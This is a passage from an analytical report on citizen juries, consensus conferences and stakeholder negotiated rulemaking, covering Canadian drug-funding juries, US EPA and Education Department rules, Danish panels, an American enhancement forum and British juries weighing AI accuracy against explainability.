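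The organizers wrote to 3,000 randomly sampled addresses, and 123 people (4.1 percent) replied. They excluded anyone who worked in health or belonged to an interest group such as a patient organization, then chose 16 jurors to match the province's population. Each juror received 400 Canadian dollars. Over two and a half days the jury heard from former health officials, a doctor who treats rare diseases, a drug company representative, a patient and a patient's parent. The jurors worked through exercises, mostly in three small groups, and did not advise on a real drug.

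In one exercise, the jurors compared 30 pairs of treatments, each with a description of how ill the patients were and how much they would gain. After a group agreed which treatment to fund, the researchers revealed that it would help only 100 people, while the rejected one would have helped 10,000. The jurors were willing to keep their choice if the 100 gained enough and the 10,000 would be reasonably well without treatment. At the start of the jury, most members ranked the number of patients as the most important of four criteria. By the end, most ranked it last, and they gave more weight to how ill patients were before treatment. They did not treat rarity itself as a reason for funding.

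The jurors were also willing to say no to a treatment, which patient groups almost never did. They were reluctant to extend the lives of people who would remain in extreme pain. They would usually pay somewhat more for a small improvement, but seldom twice as much. They put benefits to patients ahead of benefits to carers or society, but disagreed about which of those came second.

Another exercise tested how the jurors handled pressure. The researchers told them that the public was angry about a treatment they had refused to fund, and a witness playing a health official, a patient advocate or a company representative urged them to reconsider. A group that agreed to fund the treatment had to drop something else. Most jurors kept to their choices. One group decided to fund insulin pumps for diabetes and gave up a shingles vaccine, reasoning that children would live with diabetes for life and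 that pumps would let parents return to work. The group explained its choice and accepted a trade-off, which looks more like persuasion than capture, though nobody's career or treatment depended on the decision.

The design may have favoured rare diseases. Two witnesses described living with one, but no patient with a common condition spoke for the 10,000. The jurors also learned the numbers only after agreeing on a choice, and people tend to defend a decision they have just made. In a Canadian survey, the public opposed funding drugs for rare diseases at the expense of common ones. Stafinski and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and theirs to deliberation, but the witnesses and the order of the questions could explain part of it.

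### Jurors are patients too

The jurors would pay nothing extra to reduce a dose taken six times a day from ten pills to one, because the medical effect was the same. Such a panel may lack the perspective of someone who has to swallow 60 pills a day, who might value the change more highly.

Krinks, Kendall and colleagues (2015), in *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?*, object that juries rarely hear from patients as witnesses and that organizers often tell jurors to set their own experience aside. Gavin Mooney, a health economist who ran many Australian juries, told jurors that they were there as citizens and that he did not want to hear about their families' health. In one of his juries, a member rebuked another for talking about a local hospital. Krinks and colleagues argue that everyone on a jury uses health care, so the line between citizen and patient is artificial.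 Jurors who keep quiet about an illness may still let it guide their votes, and then nobody can question its influence. The rule also disadvantages people who normally reason by telling stories.

Krinks and colleagues draw their evidence from earlier studies. Researchers comparing two British juries suggested that jurors with personal experience of the issue questioned patient witnesses more sympathetically, while jurors without it judged a witness's way of life harshly. In another study, patients' testimony led to prominent recommendations, and jurors' own experiences were also crucial to the discussion. Neither finding shows that the juries reached better conclusions. Krinks and colleagues also acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied how jurors weigh one another's stories.

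There is a reason for Mooney's rule, but the rule does not distinguish between having experience of a disease and having a stake in the decision. A jury of 16 might include one person whose sister has a rare disease and nobody familiar with the condition that would lose funding. Her story could sway the other jurors more than a table of costs, and unlike a witness, she would be in the room when they decided. But a juror who once took 60 pills a day for a disease she no longer has could explain what it was like without gaining anything from the decision, as could the former fertility patients in Adelaide. A convenor could let jurors speak from experience but ask them to say whether they or their families stand to benefit, and invite patients from both sides of the choice as witnesses.

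## United States: rules and codes negotiated by organized interests

In negotiated rulemaking, a United States government procedure, delegates of organized interests draft a regulation together with the agency that will issue it, whereas in the British appraisals patient organizations give evidence and a committee decides. Negotiated rulemaking has no seats for randomly chosen citizens, so it shows how a stakeholder panel performs against the ordinary procedure, known as notice and comment, in which officials write the rule themselves. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and then issues a final version.

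### From a list of interests to a final rule

The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) describes the steps in negotiating a rule. The head of the agency first decides whether negotiation would serve the public interest. By law, she must consider whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests, whether their representatives would bargain in good faith, and whether they are likely to agree within a fixed time. She may hire a convener to identify the affected parties and assess whether talks are worthwhile.

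The agency then publishes a notice that lists the interests and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who feels left out has at least 30 days to object or apply for a seat. A committee has at most 25 members unless the agency head decides it needs more, and at least one member represents the agency. A neutral facilitator, whom the members must approve, usually runs the meetings.

Consensus means that every member agrees, unless the members unanimously adopt a looser definition. If they reach consensus, they send the agency a draft rule; otherwise, they can report the points on which they did agree. The agency normally publishes an agreed draft as its proposed rule and takes public comments on it, but it doesn't have to, and members may oppose a rule they helped to write. Schuck and Kochevar (2014) point out in *Reg Neg Redux* that a court reviewing the rule gives it no extra deference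 for having been negotiated.

Philip Harter, an administrative lawyer, made the case for negotiated rulemaking in a 1982 report to the Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. He expected opponents who met face to face to exchange better information, finish sooner and have less reason to go to court. In 1990 Congress passed a law encouraging it, mainly because its members hoped for fewer delays and lawsuits.

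### Did negotiation save time?

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese 1997) was the first test of these hopes to cover every federal agency. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings, of which 35 were finished, 19 were still under way and 13 had been abandoned. The 35 finished rules made up about 0.07 percent of all final rules issued since 1983. They took between 179 days, for a rule on drawbridges over the Chicago River, and almost seven years, for one protecting farmworkers from pesticides.

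Coglianese drew a comparison group from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had negotiated more rules than any other agency. Kerwin and Furlong had earlier timed about 150 of the EPA's more substantial rules and found that the four negotiated ones took eleven months less than average. Coglianese added the negotiated rules that their study had not covered.

| EPA rules | Number | Average days | Median days |
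|---|---|---|---|
| Kerwin and Furlong's full sample | About 150 | 1,108 | 872 |
| Negotiated rules in that study | 4 | 778 | 868 |
| All negotiated rules finished by the end of 1996 | 12 | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same 12 and three unfinished ones, as if those had ended in December 1996 | 15 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

Most of the apparent time saving disappears in the larger group, and the two studies' counts also began at different points. Kerwin and Furlong counted from the day a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system, while Coglianese counted from the public notice that the agency intended to negotiate. For the four rules timed in both studies, counting from the later date shortened the average by 131 days. Adding 131 days to the figures for the 12 rules gives an average of 1,144 days and a median of 908, both slightly above the figures for the full sample.

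The farmworker rule also has a large effect on the average. The other 11 rules averaged 876 days by Coglianese's count. But leaving the farmworker rule out would make negotiation look faster than it was, because one party walked out of those talks, and that is a normal risk of seeking unanimity. The figures are too few and too scattered to show that negotiation was slower, but they don't support the claim that it reliably saved time.

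Calendar time also doesn't measure how much work people did. An ordinary rule can sit untouched while officials deal with other things, whereas delegates negotiating a rule have to prepare for and attend a series of meetings. An internal EPA report found that the managers who negotiated for the agency spent far more time on negotiated rules than they ordinarily would on one rule.

### Did it prevent lawsuits?

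Congressional supporters of negotiated rulemaking often said that opponents challenged 80 percent of the EPA's rules in court. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by a former head of the agency, whose staff confirmed that it was based on a rough guess. Court and agency records showed 411 cases against 1,568 rules from 1987 to 1991, or about 26 percent. Among significant national rules on air pollution and hazardous waste from 1980 to 1991, opponents challenged 77 of 220, or 35 percent. Coglianese considers this second group the fairer comparison because the EPA does not negotiate its routine rules.

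Opponents took six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules to court.

| Rule | Who sued | Had they been represented? | Result by early 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in schools | An asbestos industry association, two manufacturers and two individuals | The association had signed a limited agreement | Court upheld the rule |
| Hazardous waste injected underground | Waste and chemical interests and an environmental group | Yes | Court sent one part back to the EPA |
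| Cleaner gasoline | Oil companies and their association; tank truck carriers | Oil industry yes, carriers no | The EPA agreed to changes |
| Leaks from chemical equipment | Dow and a chemical industry association | Yes | Settlement and a revised rule |
| Wood furniture coatings | Three chemical industry associations | No | Settlement talks |
| Data on drinking water | An association of water suppliers | Yes | Withdrawn after talks with the EPA |

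Six court challenges to 12 negotiated rules is a higher rate than 35 percent, but the difference could easily be chance. If each rule independently had a 35 percent chance of being challenged, six or more of the 12 would end up in court about one time in five. The result fits much less well with a White House review's claim that negotiation had cut the rate to 20 percent, because at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty. The study is therefore good evidence that negotiation did not greatly reduce lawsuits, but only weak evidence that it causes them.

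A lawsuit does not always mean that relations between the parties have broken down. Only 29 percent of the cases brought against EPA rules in the main federal court for such disputes between 1979 and 1990 ended with a ruling by a panel of judges. The parties often settle, and some sue only to preserve their right to challenge a rule while talks continue, because they must file within a few weeks or months. The water suppliers sued for this reason, then dropped their case once the agency seemed willing to meet some of their concerns.

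The case on equipment leaks gives another reason to doubt that the procedure produces better information. The chemical industry's delegates overlooked a problem with the controls on compressors, and the industry later sued and got the rule changed. An EPA official who had taken part told Coglianese that he had noticed the oversight during the talks. When each side looks after its own interests, an official who sees another party's mistake may have little reason to point it out.

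### The dispute over how to count

Harter called Coglianese's findings meaningless. He objected that measuring from government notices made negotiation look slow, since the Coast Guard and the aviation authority had each published a proposed rule before they began to negotiate. Coglianese replied that he had measured from the date an agency announced that it would negotiate, not from any earlier notice.

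Harter had a stronger point about the rule on equipment leaks. Its committee finished before Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA then made the agreement part of a much larger regulation that it did not issue until 1994. Coglianese conceded that events outside the negotiation had delayed the rule, but noted that Congress interrupts ordinary rules too. Even when he counted the rule as finished in July 1990, around the committee's last meeting, the EPA's three negotiated major air pollution rules averaged 763 days, compared with 648 for the four major air rules in Kerwin and Furlong's sample. With groups this small, the comparison shows only that the one delayed rule does not explain the lack of time savings.

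The two also disagreed about which lawsuits should count. In 1996 Harter told Congress that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule the agency had issued intact. He attributed some of the conflict over the gasoline rule to faults in Congress's law, not to the talks. Coglianese answered that unclear laws also cause challenges to ordinary rules, so a fair count must include such cases in both groups or in neither. He added that outsiders had challenged rules the negotiators found acceptable.

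Harter's test is useful for finding out whether delegates honour a bargain that the agency has kept. Coglianese's count is more useful to an agency that wants to stay out of court, because the agency has to defend the rule no matter who sues or why.

Agencies chose which rules to negotiate, and neither count corrects for that. If they chose the most contentious ones, a 50 percent rate of challenge might be a success. Coglianese thinks they did the opposite, because the official criteria favour rules with few affected parties and no conflict over fundamental values. Four of the 12 negotiated rules counted as major, about the same share as in the significant rules that Kerwin and Furlong studied. That makes a strong bias towards difficult rules unlikely, but only randomly assigning suitable rules to the two procedures could rule it out. Schuck and Kochevar also criticize the small sample and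 the reliance on one agency, though Schuck is not a neutral judge, because in 1979 he proposed bargaining over regulations.

Harter later placed more emphasis on the quality of the rules. He argued that delegates know how a factory or a school works, so the rules they write can be stricter but cheaper to follow. *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese 2001) replied that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure what negotiated and conventional rules cost and how much pollution each prevented.

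### What the participants thought

Kerwin and Laura Langbein, a specialist in public policy, interviewed 101 participants in eight negotiated EPA rulemakings and later about 50 participants in six conventional ones. Coglianese quotes a draft of their comparison, in which 85 percent of the negotiators and 76 percent of the others said taking part had been worth at least what it cost them. The difference was not statistically significant.

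The differences were clearer on other questions. Schuck and Kochevar report that, in the version Langbein and Kerwin published in 2000, negotiators were significantly more satisfied with the rule than participants in ordinary rulemaking and rated the scientific analysis behind it more highly. They also learned more, and were more likely to name other participants as a source of information. Someone who comments on an ordinary rule writes to the agency and may never hear a competitor or critic explain an objection. Learning from other participants is the best-supported benefit of negotiated rulemaking, although the evidence for it is self-reported.

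The negotiators gained these benefits but spent nearly twice as large a share of their resources as participants in ordinary rulemaking. A trade association with a large staff can do this more easily than a small environmental group, which may be one reason environmental groups were less satisfied than other participants. EPA officials gave the process its highest ratings.

The interviews may also have left out some of the unhappiest people. Only six of the 101 negotiators came from the one failed negotiation in the sample, and the researchers dropped the bitter farmworker case because they had trouble finding participants. Those who answered may have valued the experience partly because they had given so much time to it.

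In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein make the strongest case that satisfaction matters. They argue that people who help write a rule are more likely to accept it as legitimate. This is an advantage for an agency that needs thousands of companies to comply without constant inspection. But the argument concerns legitimacy among participants, and interviews with them cannot show whether anyone else accepts the rule. The EPA, which had an interest in the answer, supported the research.

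According to the Congressional Research Service, negotiators were also more likely than people who had commented on ordinary rules to believe they had affected the final text. This measures perceived rather than actual influence. A delegate may feel influential because her opponents conceded points they cared little about.

### Agreement at other people's expense

The talks on furniture coatings show how negotiators can all be content with a rule that harms someone else. Environmental groups feared that manufacturers would replace the chemicals covered by the rule with others just as dangerous. The two sides agreed to add a list of further chemicals "of potential concern", which gave the environmental groups a safeguard and took little from the manufacturers, because the coatings industry was using none of them. The companies that made the listed chemicals had no delegate on the committee,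 and three of their associations sued.

The EPA also held talks, outside the formal procedure, about haze over the Grand Canyon. The owners of a coal-fired power station and environmental groups agreed to cut the station's sulphur emissions by 90 percent, averaged over a year, and President George H. W. Bush celebrated the deal at the canyon. The talks had excluded five irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity, an obvious gap when the change was so expensive. The districts challenged the resulting rule because it would raise their costs, but they lost.

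Of the negotiators interviewed, 35 percent said that at least one affected interest had no delegate, and 12 percent said they had needed to press the EPA to let them in.

The irrigation districts and chemical associations could at least hire lawyers, but people who each have a small stake, such as drivers who pay a little more for fuel, seldom have an organization to object for them. When gasoline made under the negotiated rule went on sale, drivers complained about its price, and some people reported headaches and dizziness from an additive. A citizen panel could have shown the EPA how drivers weighed cleaner air against a higher price, though it might not have foreseen the health complaints.

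Critics see a risk of capture whenever regulated companies help write the rules. A 1996 case about student loans concerned an Education Department official's promise to follow the negotiators' consensus unless there were compelling reasons not to. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the promise sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated", and held that the companies could not enforce it. William Funk, a law professor, studied a negotiated rule on wood stoves and concluded that the parties had used scientific data as bargaining chips. The EPA then published a justification that presented the results of the bargaining as its own reasoning.

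Schuck and Kochevar reply that interest groups also influence ordinary rules, though less visibly, and that public comment and the courts can still stop a bad bargain from becoming the final rule. Those safeguards mostly help people who know about the rule and can afford to fight it. An agency that has spent a year reaching an agreement also has a reason to treat a late objection as a threat to the deal. Still, the many lawsuits show that excluded businesses, at least, could press their objections.

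### When one member can block consensus

Including more people on a committee makes unanimous agreement harder to reach. Suppose each member independently has a 97 percent chance of accepting the final text. A committee of 12 would then agree about 69 percent of the time, and a committee of 25 only about 47 percent. Real members influence one another and can change the text to win over a holdout, so these figures are only illustrative.

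The value of a veto depends on what happens if the talks fail, because the agency can then write the rule alone. A member who prefers the likely official version to the committee's draft loses little by refusing, while a member who fears the official version has to accept an imperfect compromise. In the Grand Canyon talks, the EPA had already proposed a 70 percent cut in emissions. The environmental groups thought it too weak and the owners thought it too expensive, so both had a reason to look for something better.

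The farmworker talks ended without full consensus because one party left. The EPA issued a rule anyway, and both farmers and workers continued to criticize it for years.

Agencies gradually lost interest in negotiated rulemaking. The legal scholar Jeffrey Lubbers counted 63 committees set up from 1991 to 1999 but only 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar found 13 further announcements between December 2007 and April 2013, 11 of them for committees that Congress had required. Lubbers blames the cost, the closure of the Administrative Conference in 1995, and the ease of holding informal meetings instead. The government revived the Conference in 2010, and in 2017 the Conference reviewed negotiated rulemaking and treated it as one option for involving the public, alongside less formal ways of gathering information and opinions.

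The Education Department still uses the procedure regularly because a 1998 law generally requires it to negotiate rules on student aid. Choosing committee members can be hard, as the department found under the No Child Left Behind Act. Congress wanted groups ranging from parents and test publishers to migrant and homeless children to have a say. Four non-profit organizations and a parent sued over the membership of an early committee, and the courts eventually dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Schuck and Kochevar conclude that negotiation suits a moderate number of easily identified parties with clear and conflicting interests, and that a national argument over school standards is too broad for it.

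In 2025, one of the department's committees discussed a programme that cancels the student debts of people who work in public service. The department wanted to exclude employers that it judged to have a substantial illegal purpose. The delegate for consumer advocates and legal aid groups would not agree, so the committee ended without consensus, and the department published its own rule that October. The veto put the objection on record and prevented the department from citing the committee's agreement, but it did not stop the policy.

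The other committee reached consensus in November on limits for graduate student loans. Its text set a higher limit for students of medicine, law and some other professions, but not nursing. Nursing organizations, which had no seat of their own, protested. The requirement for unanimity had protected only the interests represented on the committee. In January 2026 a committee agreed on another divisive subject, an earnings test under which college programmes could lose access to federal loans.

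### Talks on facial recognition

Bargaining over a voluntary code is different, because companies that reject the code can usually carry on as before. In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, opened talks on a voluntary privacy code for companies that use facial recognition. The agency ran the meetings, which anyone could attend, but left the participants to write the code. No regulation would follow if they failed.

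In June 2015 nine consumer and civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, withdrew. They had wanted companies to ask permission before using the technology to identify people. They said the industry would not accept this even for a company that wanted to identify strangers by name on a public street. There was precedent for the demand, as Illinois had required companies to obtain consent before collecting biometric data since 2008.

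Without a code, companies in most states could keep using facial recognition without consent, so the groups could offer only their approval in exchange for concessions. Companies that valued that approval less than the freedom to identify people had no reason to make them.

The walkout did not stop the talks, because participation was open and the remaining members could carry on. In June 2016 they published recommendations that encouraged companies to explain their practices and consider the risks to the people they identified, but did not require consent. A veto in a negotiated rulemaking can at least prevent officials from claiming that everyone agreed, whereas the privacy groups could only make their absence known and hope that readers of the recommendations would notice.

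### A code that reached agreement

The same agency had an apparent success in July 2013, when companies and consumer groups finished a draft code for mobile apps. It called for a short notice telling users which kinds of data an app collected, such as location, contacts or health information, and with whom the app shared them. Several of the consumer groups involved supported it. Agreement was easier than in the later talks because the code asked companies to describe what they did with data, not to stop doing it.

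Supporting the text of the 2013 code did not commit a company to using it, and many participants wanted to test the notice first. Some companies tried it, but it never became a standard feature of apps. The privacy labels that users now see in the two largest app stores came years later, when Apple (in December 2020) and Google (in 2022) began to require them from developers who wanted to distribute apps through their stores.

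The law gave companies a further reason not to adopt the code. The Federal Trade Commission could take action for deceiving consumers against a company that publicly adopted the code and then broke it, but a company that never adopted it faced no penalty. Europe's code for general-purpose AI, by contrast, is backed by legislation.

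## Denmark and after: lay panels judging complex technology

Delegates who negotiate a rule on gasoline or a code for mobile apps usually know the product, because their organizations make it, use it or campaign about it. Members of a citizen panel seldom know a new technology this well, so it is reasonable to ask whether they can judge it. At a minimum, they need to understand the facts well enough to follow the argument, weigh the values at stake, and notice when an expert has framed the question too narrowly. A member may have one of these abilities without the others, and might, for example, learn exactly how a genetic test works without ever asking what an insurer would do with the result.

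### How a Danish consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that assessed new technologies, developed the consensus conference in the 1980s. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the model to a 1977 American procedure in which experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes replaced the experts on the panel with citizens. Participedia counts more than 20 such conferences between 1987 and 2011. In 2011 the government dissolved the Board, and a private foundation succeeded it.

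According to Participedia, the Board recruited a panel by inviting a random sample of 2,000 people. Anyone interested had to write a letter about themselves and their motives. The Board picked 120 to 150 applicants of varied backgrounds, and 14 people served on the panel. People who write such letters are probably more confident with documents than the average citizen, so the panels' performance may overstate what citizens in general could do.

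*Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) describes the remaining steps. A planning committee of six to eight experts approves an introduction to the subject, often written by a science journalist. At preparatory meetings, the citizens write their own questions and choose experts from the committee's suggestions. The experts answer the questions in public, and the citizens then write a report, which the Board passes on to parliament and the press. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, the report is supposed to express agreement, not the result of a majority vote.

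Citizens decide what to ask before any expert has testified, which is unusual for an official hearing. But they base their questions on a briefing that the planning committee has approved, and they choose the experts from the committee's list.

### A verdict on environmental economics

In May 2003 a Danish panel spent four days examining environmental economics, which puts a money value on things like clean air so that officials can compare a policy's costs and benefits. The subject was politically sensitive. A right-of-centre government had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute that relied largely on such calculations. Its director was Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmentalists saw as an opponent.

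Nine of the 19 experts were economists. One dispute concerned the discount rate, which NICE's Citizens Council later considered for health benefits. Suppose pollution will cause damage worth 100 million kroner in 50 years. At a rate of 3 percent a year, preventing it is worth about 23 million today. At 6 percent, it is worth only about 5 million. An environmental sociologist proposed a rate of zero, which would value prevention at the full 100 million. Blok reports that the economists then had to reveal how much they disagreed with one another.

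The citizens concluded that the method could be a useful tool if its users met certain conditions:

- Every analysis should state its uncertainties openly.
- Sociologists, psychologists and medical researchers should help to design and check the studies.
- Politicians should set the goals of environmental policy and give weight to the precautionary principle, the idea that serious risks can justify action before the evidence is complete.

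The panelists also criticized surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect something like a forest, because these treat people as consumers rather than citizens. A resident might be willing to pay very little and still believe that the country has a duty to keep the forest. The economists could not have answered this criticism with more data, since it concerns what the surveys measure. The panel recognized that the framing was narrow, though it could draw on experts who were critics of the method.

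The Board may have influenced the conclusion by asking what the method's strengths and weaknesses were rather than whether the government should use it. The briefing also began from the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential. Blok thinks this framing helps explain why the citizens answered "yes, but" instead of rejecting the method.

The conference had little political effect. The parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the citizens' statement, and the Board's project coordinator called this disappointing and unusual. The government had already committed to the method. Some earlier panels may have had more influence. After the 1987 conference on gene technology, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme, although the timing alone doesn't prove the panel was the reason.

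### Six American panels on human enhancement

American researchers gathered better evidence on whether lay people learn the facts. In March 2008 they ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum on human enhancement, the use of implants, drugs and other technologies to give people new abilities. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston report in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (2008) that 74 people took part at universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. Each received $500 and a 61-page briefing. The groups met separately for a weekend, then joined one another and experts in nine two-hour online sessions, and finally met separately again to write six reports.

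The organizers recruited through advertisements and tried to exclude people with a stake in the subject. But according to the Foresight Institute's *National citizens technology forum held on nanotechnology*, one panelist was a senior associate of the institute, which promotes nanotechnology. Nine percent of the panelists were Republicans, compared with 27 percent of the public.

Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, compares panelists' answers before and after the panel. On six multiple-choice questions, the average rose from 4.0 to 5.3 correct answers. A second scale, from −6 to 12, gave extra credit for confident correct answers and deducted points for confident mistakes. On that scale the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0, so panelists had become surer of what they knew as well as more accurate.

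This is fair evidence of learning, but the study had no control group, and panelists took both tests online, where they may have been able to look up answers. The questions were also fairly basic, such as what a "transhumanist" is. Knowing that would help a panelist follow the discussion, but not judge whether an engineer's claim about a brain implant was plausible.

The panelists' opinions became less favourable to most of the specific technologies.

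| Hypothetical technology | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% | 1% | 3% |
| Bionic eyes that can zoom in | 32% | 29% | 14% | 36% |
| Sending information to the brain during sleep | 37% | 26% | 27% | 40% |
| Drugs to stop prisoners from escaping | 34% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| Sending information from one brain to another | 31% | 11% | 30% | 51% |

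The panelists thus distinguished between preventing illness and enhancing healthy people, and they did not turn against the whole field. The share who thought its benefits would exceed its risks rose from 23 to 46 percent, while the share who thought the reverse rose from 6 to 28 percent. Both shares rose mostly because people formed opinions; the share with none fell from 55 to 3 percent. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting more benefit than risk fell slightly, from 51 to 47 percent, while the share expecting more risk than benefit rose from 13 to 29 percent.

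Cobb found that neither knowledge score explained panelists' opinions or how those opinions changed. That makes sense if opinions depended on values, or on facts the test didn't cover. The finding also means that a rise in test scores doesn't guarantee that a panel based its conclusions on what its members learned.

All six reports called for effective regulation and better public information, and five gave treating disease priority over enhancement. The groups were not independent, since they had the same briefing and had spent up to 18 hours online together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Cobb also checked whether each group had moved further towards its initial majority, and found little sign of it. But each comparison involved at most 14 people, and one involved three, which is too few to support his conclusion that he could rule out social pressure.

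### Should an AI system explain its decisions?

In February 2019, two British citizens' juries considered a question that depended more on values, which was whether artificial intelligence should explain its decisions even if this made them less accurate. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each had 18 members and met for five days. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied, mostly through a job website. The organizers selected jurors to match the English population on traits such as age and education, and also on how comfortable they were with automated decisions. Each juror received £500.

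The jurors chose among three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but a person could trace all of its reasoning. System B was as accurate as the expert and could show which factors had mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The jurors considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and making a criminal justice decision based on whether an offender was likely to reoffend.

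| Use | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Job applications | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

The same 36 people voted on every use, so the difference between health care and the other settings cannot come from who was on the juries. For health care, the jurors reasoned that a wrong stroke diagnosis can kill, and that a patient offered a kidney mainly needs to know that it is a good match. In recruitment, they doubted that there was a single best candidate for an accurate system to find, and thought an explanation would help rejected applicants improve. In criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to challenge a decision that might reflect biased data.

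Those last doubts are also evidence that jurors could question a framing. The organizers had stipulated how accurate each system was, but one juror wrote that AI could not discern something as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Another thought accuracy mattered less because the data were subjective. The jurors had less opportunity to question the main premise, that making a system explainable makes it less accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model sometimes performs as well as a complex one, in which case nobody has to choose between accuracy and explanation.

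The two juries agreed closely except on recruitment. The Manchester jurors split evenly, with six votes for each of the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. Both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators, so a convenor who ran only one could have reported either a clear majority or a three-way tie.

Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey by Diprose in which 88 percent of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself. This seems to be the opposite of what the jurors said, but the survey didn't ask physicians to give up any accuracy for explanations, so a physician and a juror with the same priorities could have given different answers. Physicians may also have to answer for a system's mistakes, which gives them a reason to want explanations that jurors don't have.

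The jurors may not have needed five days to reach their view. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which people who had read only short definitions faced a similar trade-off and also put accuracy first. The juries did produce a record of the reasons people gave after questioning witnesses, which a survey of this sort cannot easily provide. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, helped pay for the juries and drew on them in its guidance that organizations should take the context of a decision into account.

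### Whether stakeholders do better

None of these studies gave stakeholders and citizens the same knowledge test. Stakeholders would probably start with higher scores, since many work with the subject every day. But they can still miss something relevant, as the American chemical industry's delegates did with a flaw in the rule on equipment leaks.

Researchers have no agreed standard for weighing values correctly, so they can only compare how consistently people reason. The best comparison is still between the two biobank forums in Western Australia. The citizens reasoned more consistently, but the comparison covered only 26 people.

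The evidence is mixed on whether stakeholders or citizens are better at noticing a narrow framing. The former fertility patients in Adelaide were more alert than the citizens to doctors' financial interests. In the same project's work on blood tests, the citizens and the experts each raised a concern the other group had missed. In Denmark, the economists had a professional stake in their method, and Blok argues that they failed to examine the values within it. The citizens were more willing to examine those values, but other specialists had pointed them out.

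### Do panels repeat the experts they hear?

The Danish citizens borrowed from the environmental sociologist who had proposed a discount rate of zero. Blok found that the sociologist's points about ethics, and about treating people as consumers, reappeared almost word for word in their statement. Before the conference, the citizens had separated ethics and culture from their scientific questions, so they may not have suspected that the method itself contained value judgments until a witness pointed this out. The case is therefore better evidence that lay people can recognize a good criticism than that they can come up with one themselves.

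The citizens did not simply follow the majority of the experts or the most specialized ones. Although economists were by far the largest group, the citizens adopted several arguments from the economists' critics. They also gave less weight to the witnesses from an ethics council and a nature conservation group, whose arguments Blok considered vague. He attributes the sociologist's success to her combination of technical experience and attention to values. But a skilled speaker with a weaker case might have done just as well, and Blok could not check why the citizens believed the sociologist because he had no access to their private discussions.

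In Britain, one juror defended a vote with evidence that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached their diagnosis. Even if that is true, patients who trust a doctor might still want an explanation from a machine. The witnesses also differed between settings. For the medical uses, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that this may have affected the votes. It could have exaggerated or reduced the difference between settings. A rejected applicant, for example, might have made the jurors care even more about explanations.

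Written material can have the same influence on a panel as a witness. The American briefing included fictional scenes, one of which described people whose brain chips left them unable to sleep without a cage fitted to the head and neck. Support for sending information to sleeping brains then fell by 11 percentage points. The panelists may have objected to the technology itself or to the cage described in the scene.

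Researchers would have to give several panels the same question and briefing, and change only the witnesses, to separate a witness's influence from the panel's own judgment. None of these studies did this. A cheaper check would be to ask members privately for their views after they read the briefing and again after they hear each witness.

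## Attempts to steer citizen panels: nuclear waste in South Australia and the budget in the United States

If a briefing or a single persuasive witness can sway a citizen panel, someone with a stake in the outcome can influence the panel without sitting on it. Suppose a city wants approval for a waste incinerator and convenes fifty residents. It can ask them only where to put the incinerator, not whether to build one. It can write the briefing itself, invite engineers from the company that would build the plant, and hire facilitators who cut short any talk of recycling. It can recruit in neighbourhoods far from the likely site. If the residents object anyway, it can quote only the parts of their report that suit it. Opponents can use some of these methods too, for example by urging supporters to volunteer or suggesting witnesses.

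Critics suspected that South Australia's 2016 citizens' juries on nuclear waste and a set of American forums on the federal budget in 2010 were being steered. In each case, critics predicted the result before the main event, and the participants reached a different one.

### The plan to import nuclear waste

In March 2015 the South Australian government set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, on whether the state should expand its nuclear industry. Kevin Scarce, a retired admiral and former state governor, led it. The commission heard 132 expert witnesses over 37 days, according to *Get to know nuclear*, a page on YourSAy, the government's consultation website. In May 2016 it recommended that the state pursue a facility for other countries' high-level waste. The plan involved 138,000 tonnes of waste, according to Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump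 plan*. Green, an anti-nuclear campaigner, considers the commission strongly biased towards the industry but acknowledges that it rejected, on economic grounds, most of the other proposals it examined.

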